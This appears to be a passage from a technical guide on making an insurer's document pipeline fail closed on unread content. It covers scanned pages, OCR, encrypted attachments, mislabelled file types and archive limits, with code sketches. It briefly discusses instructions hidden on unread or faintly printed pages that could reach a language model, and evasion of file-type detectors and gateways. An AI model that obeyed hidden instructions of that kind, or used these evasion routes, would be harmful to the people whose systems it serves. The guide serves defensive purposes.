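Some other large PDF collections can't be used to estimate these rates because of how they were built. *PubMed-OCR* (2026), which describes a collection of scientific articles with OCR text, points out that PDFA, a set of millions of web PDFs from the SafeDocs crawl, largely leaves out scanned pages. PDFA's text came from the PDFs' own text objects, so a page without any was unlikely to be included. An insurer would similarly underestimate its share of scans if it used only the documents already in its index.

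Web PDFs are mostly documents such as reports and manuals, and people who photograph letters on their phones may well send a higher proportion of scans. If 6,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily files are PDFs, even a 10% share would mean 600 scans a day, twice the 300 unreadable files assumed earlier. Sending them all to reviewers at $15 each would cost $9,000 a day. At four pages each, they would total 2,400 pages. Hugging Face's OCR model read about five pages a second on one high-end graphics processor, so one processor could handle the day's scans in about eight minutes. The insurer should try OCR before sending scans to reviewers.

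### Telling a blank page from an unread one

Suppose a policyholder scans a 12-page claim and emails it as a 4.8-megabyte PDF, and the parser returns no characters. The following checks would establish whether the pages are blank. The first few take very little computation. The measurements are invented but realistic.

1. Look at the parser's status. The record shows that a real PDF parser ran, reached the end of the file and raised no exception. If it named EmptyParser or showed a timeout, the remaining checks could wait until someone had repaired the pipeline and run the file again.

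2. Compare the file's size with the text. The claim takes up 400 kilobytes a page and has no characters. A blank page from a word processor needs a few kilobytes at most, so these pages probably contain pictures. This is only a hint, because a scan of an empty sheet also records the grain of the paper, while a typed page in pure black and white may compress to less than 50 kilobytes.

3. Count the pages. There are 12, so the pipeline needs 12 separate answers before it can call the file blank or read.

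4. Try a second parser. At the speed Hugging Face measured for PyMuPDF, 12 pages take about a twentieth of a second. Here it also returns nothing, which makes a fault in the first parser less likely.

5. Turn each page into an image and look for ink. At 100 dots per inch, a US letter page has 935,000 dots. The program counts those that differ clearly from the colour of the paper. On pages 1 to 11 at least 2% of the dots do, and on page 12 about 90 dots do, which is dust. Page 12 is the empty back of the last sheet.

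6. Run OCR on the 11 pages with ink. Ten return text, and page 7, a photograph of a collapsed ceiling, returns none.

The text from the ten pages now goes through the same inspection as the text of any other letter. The pipeline records page 12 as blank and sends only page 7, a photograph, to a reviewer, who would otherwise have to read all 12 pages. The file stays unresolved until the reviewer has seen page 7.

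A second parser helps most when the first has a bug. In *Ingest-attachment sometimes recognizes files as empty*, a thread on a user forum for the search engine Elasticsearch, Elasticsearch was using Tika 1.24 and repeatedly returned no content for a Word document. Another program, using Tika 1.26, extracted the text. For PDFs, Apache Tika's guide suggests trying the text tool of PDFBox, the library Tika relies on. This shows whether the fault lies in Tika or in PDFBox, but the two share so much code that they will often miss the same text. PDFBox's tool also leaves out annotations and form fields, so on a fillable claim form it could return the printed questions without the policyholder's answers.

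The ink check has to come before OCR because newer OCR models generate text much as a language model does, and can write words that aren't on the page. Hugging Face noticed that pages with little or no text often produced invented content, and used another model to find and discard it. An OCR model given page 12 might produce a paragraph about a burst pipe, which the insurer would then index as part of the claim. Hugging Face's OCR model also sometimes repeated itself until it reached its length limit, so the pipeline should check for repetition before it accepts a page as read.

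The ink check can miss text too. A sender could use grey letters so pale that a reviewer would see a blank page, but a model that reads page images might still read them. The program should therefore stretch the contrast first, then compare each pixel with the surrounding paper rather than with a fixed shade of black. This will flag some dirty but harmless scans. The program should also include comments and filled form fields when it makes the image, since both can contain text.

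If all 12 pages had been empty and the PDF had no attachments, the pipeline could have recorded the claim as blank. Somebody should still have told the policyholder, since she would probably have put the sheets in the scanner upside down.

### Three pages read out of twelve

Suppose the first three pages of the claim are a typed letter and the other nine are scanned invoices. The parser returns 24 harmless elements, all from the letter, and reports that it reached the end of the file. The three-verdict function would then wrongly return "clean" with nine pages unread.

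The elements carry page numbers, so the repair is to make the function account for every page before it can return "clean":

```python
accounted = pages_with_text | pages_blank | pages_reviewed
if accounted != set(range(1, page_count + 1)):
    return "unresolved"
```

Here the vertical bars combine three lists of page numbers and remove duplicates. For the claim, the combined list contains only pages 1, 2 and 3 until the pipeline has run the ink check and OCR on the rest.

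Page-level failures can cause the same gap. Unstructured's *Document processing issues* describes an error that stops a job when too many pages fail, "exceeding some internal failure threshold". A document with fewer failures presumably goes through with some pages missing. One possible cause of page failures is a spending or usage limit on the model that reads the pages, so the same file could come back complete on one run and incomplete on a later one.

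A tool may also skip files inside other files. Unstructured's email function processes attachments only if the caller asks it to. Otherwise, an email that says "please see attached" returns one harmless element, although the whole claim is in the attachment. In Apache Tika 4.0.0, a program that calls a specific parser directly without specifying how to handle embedded files gets no content from those files and no exception. For such formats, the pipeline should count attachments, sheets, slides and embedded pictures, as it counts the pages of a PDF, and require a result for each.

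Checking a sample of pages would take less computation, and it suits some purposes. Hugging Face's program for choosing between ordinary parsing and OCR checked eight random pages per document. If nine pages out of 12 are scans, a sample of eight must include at least five of them. But if only one page is a scan, the sample misses it a third of the time, and in a 100-page document it misses it 92% of the time. Hugging Face was collecting training data and could tolerate losing an occasional page, but missing one page is a greater risk when a sender may have hidden an instruction on it.

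Many pipelines use a simpler rule and treat a document as unread if it averages fewer than, say, 50 characters a page. If the three typed pages in the claim have 2,000 characters each, the average over 12 pages is 500, and the file passes. Applying the rule to each page would catch the nine invoices, but not if a fax machine had added "Received 14 March 09:12 from 555-0142, page 5 of 12" to the top of each one as text. That line has 51 characters, so the page would pass even though the parser had read none of the invoice itself.

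The same rule also flags pages that are fine. The photograph of the ceiling has no words in it, and a builder's floor plan may have only the names of four rooms. A reviewer would see such pages every day, release nearly all of them and perhaps stop looking carefully. No threshold works well, because lowering it to let the floor plan through would also let more stamped invoices through.

Comparing the text with the ink works better. The program makes an image of the page, paints over the box around each word the parser returned, and checks how much ink is left. An ordinary typed page has almost none left, except perhaps a logo, but the stamped invoice keeps nearly all of its ink and so goes to OCR. The photograph and the floor plan will still have plenty of uncovered ink after OCR, so this method can't clear them alone, but it shows the reviewer which parts of the page yielded no text. The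 insurer could also train a classifier to recognise ordinary photographs of damage, provided it first checks them for words, since a photograph of a ceiling can include a handwritten sign.

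## Encrypted and password-protected files

Text recognition can read most photographed letters, but not an encrypted letter. Encryption scrambles a file's contents so that only someone with the right key can read them, and a password usually generates or unlocks that key. The encryption rarely covers the whole file. Most formats leave a label unencrypted so that ordinary software can detect when to ask for a password, and a pipeline can read this label without the key.

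### Recognising encryption from the outside

These are the labels in the formats an insurer is most likely to receive. PGP and S/MIME are the two main standards for encrypting email.

| Format | Sign of encryption | What usually stays readable |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | An "/Encrypt" entry in the trailer, which tells software where to start reading | The file's structure, often including the number of pages |
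| ZIP | One bit in a flag field, separate for each file in the archive | The names and sizes of the files |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint since 2007 | A container with a part named "EncryptedPackage" | Little except the encryption settings |
| PGP email | The declared type "multipart/encrypted", or a line containing "BEGIN PGP MESSAGE" | Sender, recipients, date and usually the subject |
| S/MIME email | The declared type "application/pkcs7-mime" with the subtype "enveloped-data" | Sender, recipients, date and usually the subject |

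Each file in a ZIP archive has its own encryption flag, so an archive can hold three ordinary letters and one locked spreadsheet. A parser that skips the spreadsheet still returns plenty of text from the letters. The pipeline therefore has to check the flag on every file.

Password-protected Office files can mislead type detection. A modern Word document is a ZIP archive and starts with a ZIP archive's opening bytes. When its author sets a password, Word encrypts the document and puts it in the type of container Word 97 used, so the opening bytes suggest an old Office file. Broadcom, which owns the Symantec security products, describes a case in which data-leak prevention software missed password-protected Office 2016 files. The administrator had selected several older encrypted formats, but the software classified these files as "Encrypted Office Open XML", a separate option.

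A similar gap affects email. *Microsoft 365 Data Loss Prevention and Encrypted Message Type Exceptions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2022) describes a rule meant to let sensitive data through if the message was encrypted. The rule didn't match messages protected by Microsoft's own encryption service, because the software treats encrypted, signed and permission-controlled messages as different types. A test for "encrypted" should therefore list every type it covers, and the insurer should try it on a sample of each.

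A message encrypted with PGP or S/MIME often has no password to ask for. The sender's software encrypts the message with a random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt the random key. If the private key for the claims address is only on one employee's laptop, the pipeline can't read the message until she decrypts it.

### Files that are encrypted but open anyway

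Many PDFs with an "/Encrypt" entry open without a password. The format allows two passwords, one for opening the file and one for lifting restrictions on printing, editing or copying. If the author sets only the second, software can derive the key from a blank opening password and values stored in the file, so anyone can read the text. The restrictions are stored as bits in the file and take effect only if the reading program enforces them.

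An invoice exported with editing switched off can open without a password, but a filter that looks only for a protection label will still hold it. On a Cisco user forum, Doug (2021), in *Password protected attachments in email*, complained that his mail gateway was quarantining these restricted files as well as files that needed a password to open, when he wanted to hold only the second kind. He thought the software's test for protection treated the two as the same. Another user replied that version 14 could scan protected attachments and would let the restricted ones through because it could read them.

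A pipeline should also try to open the file with a blank password, and classify it as locked only if that fails. Some parsers do not extract text from a PDF whose author has forbidden copying. Version 0.6.2 of Unstructured's library added detection of this copy protection, according to a changelog reposted by Safety, a company that tracks Python packages. When necessary, the library now switches to the "hi_res" method, which works from an image of the page.

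Before Excel asks the user for a password, it tries a built-in one, "VelvetSweatshop". If a sender encrypts a workbook with that password, it opens normally for the claims handler, but a scanner that doesn't try the password gets only scrambled data. The pipeline should try it along with the blank password.

### An error or an empty list

A parser can raise an error when it can't decrypt a file, which makes the program calling it unlikely to treat the file as a blank page. Apache Tika has an exception specifically for encrypted documents. The changelog of Reducto, which sells a document parser, lists a fix that makes password-protected Word and PowerPoint files fail fast.

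According to its documentation, Unstructured's email function takes the quieter course with PGP messages, returning only an empty list and a warning.

Suppose the policyholder's solicitor sends the insurer such a message. The function recognises the PGP label, logs its warning and returns the empty list, which is all the calling program receives. If that program is the five-line check that admits any file without findings, it admits the message and records it as clean. The message is then listed as clean in one log and encrypted in another, and probably nobody compares them.

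The three-verdict function would return "unresolved" because it requires at least one element. If the file's record also includes the warning, staff can see that the message needs a key rather than OCR.

The function may also miss some PGP messages. According to Unstructured's *feat*, the note on the code change that added the detection, it follows RFC 2015, the standard for labelling PGP email. Some people paste encrypted text into the body of an ordinary message, which has no such label. The function would probably return that text as an ordinary element, and the scanner would find nothing harmful in it and pass the message as clean. Counting elements can't detect this, so the pipeline should search the returned text for the "BEGIN PGP MESSAGE" line.

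Unstructured has since rewritten the function, as Unstructured's *rfctr(email): eml partitioner rewrite* records. The documentation still shows a kind of input that the rewrite removed, so its account of PGP may be out of date as well. The insurer can check its installed version with a sample message that Unstructured supplies:

```python
from unstructured.partition.email import partition_email
print(partition_email(filename="example-docs/eml/fake-encrypted.eml"))
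```

It should run the same test with an S/MIME message, which the documentation's note on encryption doesn't mention.

Software that decrypts mail can fail quietly too. Symantec's PGP Encryption Server can decrypt incoming messages for a whole organisation. Broadcom's *Certain email messages cannot be parsed by PGP Encryption Server* explains that when the server can't parse a message, it passes the message on unprocessed and writes a warning in the mail log. A pipeline behind that server may therefore receive messages that are still encrypted.

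A warning is more useful when the next reader will see it. The mail program Evolution adds "Could not parse PGP/MIME message" to the message it displays. Enterprise Vault, an email archive, shows a notice in place of the preview when it can't display encrypted content, and users can still find the message by attributes such as its sender. The insurer's search page could do the same for a locked claim.

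### What mail gateways do with locked attachments

Mail gateways, which check messages before they reach anyone's inbox, have dealt with locked attachments for years. Many let them through by default.

Microsoft's Safe Attachments service opens attachments on a virtual computer to check for harmful behaviour. Dan_Snape (2022), in *Safe attachments and encrypted or password protected attachments*, asked what it did with locked files and couldn't find an answer in the documentation. After he sent feedback, Microsoft added an answer, which he quoted on the forum. The service couldn't examine such a file, so it would deliver the message, and "the recipient receives no warning" that the attachment hadn't been scanned. A later version of Microsoft's page omits this sentence and doesn't describe what happens to password-protected files.

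Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* (2026), a July notice to administrators, announced a setting that quarantines a message if the service can't scan its password-protected attachment. Microsoft planned to release the setting worldwide in August 2026 and to some US government customers by October. It is off by default, so an organisation that doesn't turn it on will presumably keep receiving unscanned files.

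According to Broadcom's *Configuring rules to address unscannable and encrypted files*, Symantec's gateway for Microsoft Exchange by default quarantines malformed files and files that exceed its scanning limits, but only logs encrypted ones. The same page warns that people can encrypt infected files on purpose. The administrator can change each rule and set a different action for trusted senders.

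Trend Micro's *About Encrypted and Password Protected Files* describes the same default in PortalProtect, which guards Microsoft's SharePoint document store. PortalProtect doesn't scan encrypted files, and its default action for them is "Pass". If the administrator chooses quarantine instead, PortalProtect reports to SharePoint that the file is infected, apparently because SharePoint has no way to record a file as unresolved.

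ClamAV, a free antivirus scanner, does not alert on encrypted archives or documents unless the operator turns those alerts on, according to *clamd.conf*, the manual for its settings file. By default, a pipeline that treats the absence of an alert as a clean result will therefore pass a locked ZIP file. An insurer that uses ClamAV should turn on the AlertEncrypted setting.

Of these products, only the gateway in OPSWAT's *Password protected attachments* blocks encrypted files by default, because it can't see their contents. Mimecast's *Attachment Protect* describes an option that lets the administrator choose whether the gateway delivers or holds encrypted files.

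Criminals have exploited the permissive defaults. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported in October 2020 that people spreading the Emotet malware had started attaching password-protected archives to get past email gateways.

The vendors can reasonably argue that a person usually opens the attachment, and that their antivirus software can scan it once they have typed the password, as one of the replies to Dan_Snape pointed out. A document pipeline has no such second check. If the insurer's system finds the password in the covering email and opens the file after the gateway has passed it, the text may go straight to the language model.

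### A rule that requires decryption

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), guidance for government and large organisations, takes the opposite view from most vendors. Control ISM-1293, revised in June 2026, requires organisations to decrypt files passing through a gateway in either direction so that its content filters can check them. The control applies at every classification level, including to networks with no classified data.

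The agency gives three reasons: encryption can hide malicious code coming in, stolen data going out, and material too highly classified for the gateway. Only malicious code matters much at a claims mailbox, but an insurer that used the same check on outgoing mail would also care about stolen data.

A gateway can't decrypt a file under ISM-1293 without the key, and a companion control requires it to block any file it can't inspect. An insurer could adopt both rules, but it would receive far more locked files from strangers than a government network that can tell its partners how to send documents.

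The same guidelines also tell organisations to decrypt and inspect web traffic. At Equifax, a credit-reporting company breached in 2017, this kind of inspection had failed without anyone noticing. The company had a device to inspect encrypted traffic on its network, but the digital certificate it needed had expired, so traffic passed through uninspected. According to a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the attackers ran commands and removed data over encrypted connections for about 76 days. Equifax discovered them after its staff replaced the certificate and the device showed suspicious traffic.

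The Accountability Office says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee wrote in a 2018 report that it had been out of date for 19 months. On either account, nobody fixed the problem for most of a year, because the website behind the device worked normally. If the device had blocked traffic that it couldn't inspect, the website would have gone down on the day the certificate expired, and someone would have renewed it. Equifax would then have had a working inspection device long before the attackers arrived, although the flaw they used to get in, in the website's software, would still have been unpatched.

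### Opening a locked file

Suppose the solicitor sends a password-protected ZIP archive containing a letter, some photographs and a medical report that has its own password. The pipeline finds the encryption flags, tries a blank password without success, records the archive as unresolved and quarantines it.

A mail gateway can try any password in the covering email. OPSWAT's gateway searches the message for text matching certain patterns, and also tries a list of passwords the administrator has supplied. Cisco's gateway has been able to analyse a protected attachment since version 14.0 if the password is in the message. Scanners differ in which encrypted files they can open. ClamAV's *Passwords for archive files* describes an experimental feature that, as of version 0.99, worked only on ZIP files encrypted with the older of the two common methods.

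That older method checks a password by comparing a single byte, so about one wrong password in 256 passes. If the pipeline tries 500 passwords, about two wrong ones will pass on average and produce gibberish, which a scanner may well classify as harmless. ZIP files also store a checksum of the original contents, and the pipeline should accept a password only if the decrypted file matches it.

These automatic attempts can save a lot of work. Suppose 60 of the insurer's 300 unreadable files have an encryption label. If 20 of them have only editing restrictions, the blank password opens those. Doug estimated on the forum that the password came with the email "about 50/50". That is one administrator's guess, but if it holds for the remaining 40 files, another 20 open automatically. People then have to handle only 20 files, which costs $300 a day instead of $900.

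An employee should get the password for a protected file through a separate channel, such as a call to the solicitor's office on a number already in the insurer's records. That way, someone who intercepts the email doesn't also get the password, and the call confirms that the solicitor sent the file. Calling a number in the email's signature wouldn't confirm this, because anyone who forged the email could have supplied the number.

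Some gateways instead prompt the recipient for the attachment's password. Microsoft's new setting lets users release a message by typing that password, and the service opens and tests the file before delivering the message. Microsoft tells users never to enter their account password there. A fake quarantine notice would be a good way to collect account passwords, so an insurer that uses quarantine notices should teach its staff what the real ones look like.

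The pipeline should decrypt the file on a machine with no network access, which the operator wipes afterwards, because opening the file may trigger malicious code. It should also keep the original bytes, because a digital signature on the encrypted file no longer matches once the contents change.

Next comes inspection of every layer. The function below calls itself on each item that it finds inside another:

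```python
def inspect(item, passwords, depth=0):
    if depth > MAX_DEPTH:
        return "unresolved"
    if marked_as_encrypted(item):
        tries = ["", "VelvetSweatshop"] + passwords
        opened = decrypt(item, tries)
        if opened is None:
            return "unresolved"
        return inspect(opened, passwords, depth + 1)
    parts = unpack(item)
    if not parts:
        return verdict(item)
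    results = [inspect(p, passwords, depth + 1) for p in parts]
    if "harmful" in results:
        return "harmful"
    if "unresolved" in results:
        return "unresolved"
    return "clean"
```

Here `unpack` returns every file inside an archive, including the locked ones. For an email, it returns the body as well as the attachments. An item with nothing inside it goes to the three-verdict function, which marks an empty archive as unresolved. The solicitor's archive is clean only if the letter, the photographs and the medical report are all clean. If nobody has the report's password, the whole archive stays unresolved, although the insurer could release the letter separately with a note that the report is missing.

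Older gateways often handled only the first layer of password protection. An earlier version of OPSWAT's product, for example, could handle passwords only on the outermost items. Since version 5.5.1, the product has accepted up to ten passwords per email, and the rescan fails if any of them is wrong or missing.

Limits on nesting depth and file size are needed because an attacker can exhaust the scanner with nested archives or a huge file compressed into a tiny one. The Australian Signals Directorate advises setting resource limits and stopping the check when an archive exceeds them. A stopped check should count as unresolved, but ClamAV by default raises no alert when a file exceeds its limits of 17 nesting levels or 100 megabytes.

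Finally, the pipeline has to act on the inspection result, regardless of whether the file is password-protected. In 2022, a user in the Cisco thread reported that his gateway had successfully decrypted and scanned an attachment, but a later filter had quarantined it anyway. The filter tested for a password, which scanning doesn't remove. He asked for a way to distinguish locked files that the gateway had scanned from those it hadn't, which a stored verdict would provide.

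Administrators of Microsoft's quarantine can release a message without the attachment's password. That may be acceptable when the message is going to one careful person, but the insurer's pipeline should still treat the attachment as unresolved and keep it out of the index.

### The case against decrypting

Lawyers, banks and doctors encrypt files because the wrong reader could do harm with them. Decrypting a file creates a readable copy that the sender had tried to avoid, and further copies may end up in temporary folders, logs and backups. If the text is added to a retrieval index, a doctor's report sent to one claims handler could appear in an answer to any colleague whose question matches it.

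The hold-or-release rule should include this cost. If decrypting a confidential file creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a leak that would cost the insurer $200,000, that risk adds an expected $20 to the $15 cost of review. With the other numbers unchanged, holding and decrypting the file pays only if a harmful file would cost more than about $2,300, up from $1,000. For a file with the medical records of thousands of people, the threshold would be far higher.

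The objection is weaker when the password is in the same email, since anyone who intercepted the message could already open the file. The index is still a concern, because the sender probably didn't expect the whole claims department to be able to search the file's contents.

The insurer can reduce the number of decrypted copies when files need decrypting. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a dedicated, secure system for decrypting files that must stay confidential. Check Point's *Password Protected Attachments Protection* describes a gateway that deletes the password after inspection and delivers the original, still password-protected, if the attachment is clean. The insurer could likewise delete the decrypted copy after the scan, or let only the people working on that claim see the indexed passages.

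The Directorate also lets organisations exempt internet banking from its rule on inspecting web traffic, to protect their users' privacy. It offers no similar exception for encrypted files. A locked attachment brings a stranger's document into the organisation, which does not happen when an employee views her own bank account online.

Confidentiality is a good reason not to decrypt a file, but it doesn't justify sending the file to the language model, which can't use the locked contents. The insurer can instead deliver the locked report to the intended handler, who opens it on her own computer, where antivirus software can check it. The claim's record shows that the report exists and that the model hasn't read it. If the handler later wants the model to summarise the report, someone will have to decrypt it for the pipeline, and it should then go through the same inspection as the solicitor's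 letter.

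## Unknown and mislabelled file formats

The pipeline can usually identify an encrypted file from its label, even though it can't open the file. It may not recognise a drawing from a builder's design software at all. Other files arrive with the wrong label, such as a photograph whose name ends in ".pdf". If the pipeline chooses a parser based on a wrong or missing label, the parser may return nothing, or it may return nonsense that the scanner then passes.

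### How software determines a file's type

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Extension, such as ".pdf" | Which program will probably open the file on the recipient's computer | Anything about the bytes |
| Declared type, such as "application/pdf" | What the sender's software took the file to be | Anything about the bytes |
| Signature bytes | That the file isn't of a type whose signature it lacks | That the rest of the file matches the signature |
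| Full structural validation | That the whole file follows the format's rules | That the file is harmless |
| Learned classifier | The most probable type, even for formats without a signature | That the most probable type is the right one |

A matching file extension and declared type may be only one piece of evidence, because many mail programs derive the declared type from the extension.

A file's signature, the opening bytes that mark its type, is better for ruling types out than for confirming them. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) treats a matching signature as necessary but not sufficient to identify a type. Every Windows program starts with the letters "MZ", but a text file could too. Android apps, Java programs and modern Word documents are all ZIP archives, so a detector has to look past the opening bytes to tell a document from a program.

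Most plain-text formats have no signature, so detectors look for typical words and punctuation, which is a fragile method. For example, the standard Unix tool `file`, which uses the signature library libmagic, recognised one line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign.

Structural validation is the most reliable way to determine a file's format, because a program reads the whole file and checks it against the format's rules. However, each format needs its own validator, and some files satisfy the rules of two formats.

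### Magika and its test results

Magika, a free tool from Google, replaces hand-written signatures with a small neural network. In the version Fratantonio and colleagues describe, the network reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file and outputs a probability for every file type it supports.

Magika's training set contained 24 million files of 113 types, and its test set contained 1.2 million others, about 10,000 of each type. The files came from GitHub, which hosts source code, and VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files. Each tool was scored by F1. For PDFs, for example, F1 is high only if the tool labels most PDFs as PDFs and most of the files it labels as PDFs are PDFs. Magika averaged 99%, while the best existing tool, `file` in one of its two modes, averaged 88% on the types it supports.

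Most of the gain came from text formats such as source code. Both tools scored 100% on PDFs and JPEG photographs and 99% on modern Word documents, so an insurer that receives little else would gain almost nothing by switching from `file` to Magika. An insurer that also receives ZIP archives would notice a difference, because `file` scored 56% on them and Magika scored 99%.

The researchers left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus program had flagged, because malicious files are more likely to be disguised as another type. The 99% figure therefore applies mostly to files that are not disguised. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that a sender could deliberately cause Magika to misidentify a file's type inside Gmail's malware scanner. Google has since deployed a hardened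 version there.

Testing equal numbers of each type also makes the labels on rare types look more reliable than they would be in a mailbox. Suppose 99% of the files Magika labels as a certain type in such a test are of that type. Magika then wrongly gives that label to about 100 of the 1.12 million files of other types, or one in 11,200. If only 10 of the insurer's 10,000 daily files are of that type, the same error rate adds about 0.9 wrong labels a day, so only about 92% of the labels for that type are right.

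Two later tests gave Magika lower scores. In *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) measured Magika's average F1 at 91% on code and text files, but only 31% on plain text. Their own rival model also did worst on plain text, at 79%. They attribute this to the test files, since many text files on GitHub contain code or configuration. Bommarito (2026), who also presents a rival model in *MimeLens*, found that Magika agreed with labels derived from libmagic on 72% of 1,024 files, after allowing for known differences in naming. He warns that those labels are not objective truth.

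Some of these mistakes wouldn't matter at a mailbox. For example, if Magika labelled a plain-text letter as Python code, Unstructured's library would still process it with the same text function.

Magika's treatment of doubtful files suits a quarantine. Each type has its own confidence threshold, and if no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label for text or for unknown binary data. The project's guide, Google's *Magika*, lists three prediction modes. The loosest, "best-guess", returns the most likely type regardless of confidence, so a pipeline that fails closed should use "high-confidence". The pipeline should also read the final answer from the "output" field. If the network assigns a probability of only 44% to a file being an Outlook message, the "dl" field may contain "Outlook" while "output" contains "unknown".

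Magika may still fail to return "unknown" for an unfamiliar format. Fratantonio and colleagues tested that label with random bytes, on which Magika scored 94%. Unlike random bytes, a design drawing has headers, tables and repeated structures, so the network could misclassify it with high confidence as a format from its training data.

Nasr and colleagues report that Google has said Magika left 3% of files unidentified. At that rate, 300 of the insurer's 10,000 daily files would be unidentified, although its mail is probably less varied than the files Google handles.

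Magika 1.0, the first stable version, came out in November 2025 and roughly doubled the number of file types it detects to more than 200, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). The latest Python release listed in Google's *Magika Python Package* is 1.0.3, from May 2026, and the command-line tool has reached 1.1.0 (*github google/magika cli/v1.1.0*). The pipeline should store the detector's version with each label so that staff can tell whether a label changed because of a new file or a new detector release.

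### What happens to an unknown type

A pipeline that recognises an "unknown" result from a detector can raise an error, skip the file, guess from the extension, or read the bytes as plain text. But the result is easy to miss. For content it can't identify, libmagic returns "application/octet-stream", which has the same form as any other type, so a program that checks only whether it received a type will carry on. Some detectors have no "unknown" result. Fratantonio and colleagues found that one of these, guesslang, which the code editor VS Code uses to identify programming languages, assigned a language even to random text.

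Unstructured's software raises an error when it does not recognise a file's type. According to Unstructured, its document-processing server accepts a ".dif" file, an old format for exchanging spreadsheets, if the file has Unix line endings, but reports an unknown type if it has Windows line endings. The error inconveniences an honest sender, but it lets the calling program detect that the file has not been read and record it as unresolved.

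Skipping the file lets an overnight job process the rest. But if the job keeps no list of skipped files, nobody will know that the builder's drawing was left out.

Identifying a file's type from its extension lets the sender choose the parser. Unstructured's library identifies types with libmagic but falls back to the extension if libmagic isn't available. If an operator rebuilds the server and forgets to install libmagic, this changes how the pipeline identifies every file, possibly without showing an error. The library also lets the calling program bypass detection by stating the type itself. This saves time, but if a mail program copies the type from the email header, the library uses the sender's unverified claim. For a document at a web address, the library by default uses the type that the web server declares, so whoever runs that server chooses the parser.

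Reading the bytes as plain text is the most dangerous fallback, because it always appears to work. Some tools that load folders of documents for language models use this fallback. Latin-1, a common text encoding, assigns a character to each of the 256 possible byte values, so it can decode any file. A one-megabyte drawing becomes about a million characters of gibberish. The parser reaches the end and returns many elements, and the scanner reads them all and finds no harmful sentence. The three-verdict function then returns "clean" because the file has met every condition.

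The same thing can happen to a Word letter that arrives as "letter.txt". Word compresses the text, so the scanner can't read it, but a later program that recognises Word files could.

A test of the decoded text would catch most such cases. The pipeline should leave a file unresolved if it isn't valid UTF-8, the most common text encoding, or if it contains many control characters. Binary data is almost never valid UTF-8 unless it is very short. Some legitimate text isn't valid UTF-8 either, such as the Chinese file that Tika couldn't identify, so a reviewer or a second detector should try other encodings before anyone rejects the file.

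### An allowlist in which the evidence must agree

An allowlist applies Saltzer and Schroeder's permission rule to file types. The insurer names the types it accepts, and the pipeline holds everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate's control ISM-0649 requires this of gateways. The directorate gives the example of an email gateway that might accept only Microsoft Office files and PDFs.

A list of forbidden types can fail after a routine upgrade. Version 5.41 of `file` labelled Windows programs "application/x-dosexec", but version 5.44 labels them "application/vnd.microsoft.portable-executable". A mailbox that blocked only the old name would let Windows programs through after the upgrade. An allowlist would include neither name, so the programs would stay out. If an upgrade instead changed the label for PDFs, the allowlist would send every PDF to quarantine, and the insurer's staff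 would soon notice.

The Directorate lists separate checks for the extension, which indicates the purported type, the file's header, which indicates the actual type, and the format, which tests whether the file conforms to its specification. Control ISM-1284 requires content validation, such as format checks, because malformed content may be a sign of malicious code. The insurer can combine the three checks like this:

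```python
ALLOWED = {
    ".pdf":  ("pdf",  valid_pdf),
    ".docx": ("docx", valid_docx),
    ".jpg":  ("jpeg", valid_jpeg),
}

def accepted_type(name, data):
    rule = ALLOWED.get(extension(name))
    if rule is None:
        return "unresolved"
    expected, is_valid = rule
    if detect(data) != expected or not is_valid(data):
        return "unresolved"
    return expected
```

The function returns a type only if the extension is on the list, the detector finds the matching type and the validator accepts the whole file. Otherwise it returns "unresolved". A mail program should normally compare the declared type as well, but treat "application/octet-stream" as if no type had been declared, since some mail programs put it on every attachment.

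The list should include only file types that the insurer can both parse and scan. If builders often send drawings, the insurer can either buy software that reads them or ask for PDFs.

Many disagreements have innocent causes. Someone may rename an iPhone photo to ".jpg" without converting it, and some office systems export a web page with an Excel extension. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 10,000 daily files have a mismatch, and in 150 of them the detector and the validator agree on another type on the list. The pipeline can copy each of those 150 files, give the copy the right extension, inspect it with the right parser, and admit only the copy. Later programs will then identify the file as the scanner did. People would review only the remaining 50, which would cost $750 a day instead of the $3,000 needed to review all 200.

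The Directorate requires a gateway to block files it can't inspect (ISM-0651) and to quarantine suspicious files until someone has reviewed them (ISM-0652). A photograph with the wrong extension counts as suspicious, but a drawing that no program can parse would have to be blocked. An insurer has reason to quarantine the drawing too, because it may be evidence for a claim and someone can ask the builder for a readable copy.

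### Archives

ISM-1289 requires gateways to unpack archives, since a filter that doesn't recognise an archive will miss the files inside. The function that opened the solicitor's archive already inspects every layer, and the pipeline should also check each file inside against the allowlist.

This rule is stricter than it sounds, because archives often contain files that nobody meant to send. A ZIP file made on a Mac may include a hidden ".DS_Store" file that records how a folder looked on screen. If every member must be on the allowlist, one such file will hold up forty photographs of a burst pipe. The pipeline can safely use a file's name as a reason to discard it, but not to admit it, since a sender could call anything ".DS_Store". Discarding is safe only if the pipeline deletes the file and doesn't deliver the original archive.

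The usual compression method in ZIP files can shrink repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000, so a 10-megabyte attachment may expand to 10 gigabytes. In enforcing its size limit, the pipeline shouldn't rely on the sizes listed in the archive, because the sender can falsify them. It should count the bytes as they come out:

```python
def read_member(member, budget):
    data = b""
    for chunk in member.chunks():
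        budget.bytes_left -= len(chunk)
        if budget.bytes_left < 0:
            raise LimitReached
        data += chunk
    return data
```

A single size limit covers all the members of an archive together. If each member had its own limit of 100 megabytes, an archive of 1,000 members could still expand to 100 gigabytes. The pipeline needs a cap on the number of members as well as on nesting depth, because a million tiny files can overload a scanner without using much space.

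Reaching any of these caps leaves the whole archive unresolved, even if every member checked so far was clean, because a sender could have put the clean ones first. The insurer can base its caps on past mail. If the largest genuine archive in a year unpacked to 300 megabytes and had three layers, caps of one gigabyte and six layers would rarely delay an honest claim.

### Tolerant and strict parsing

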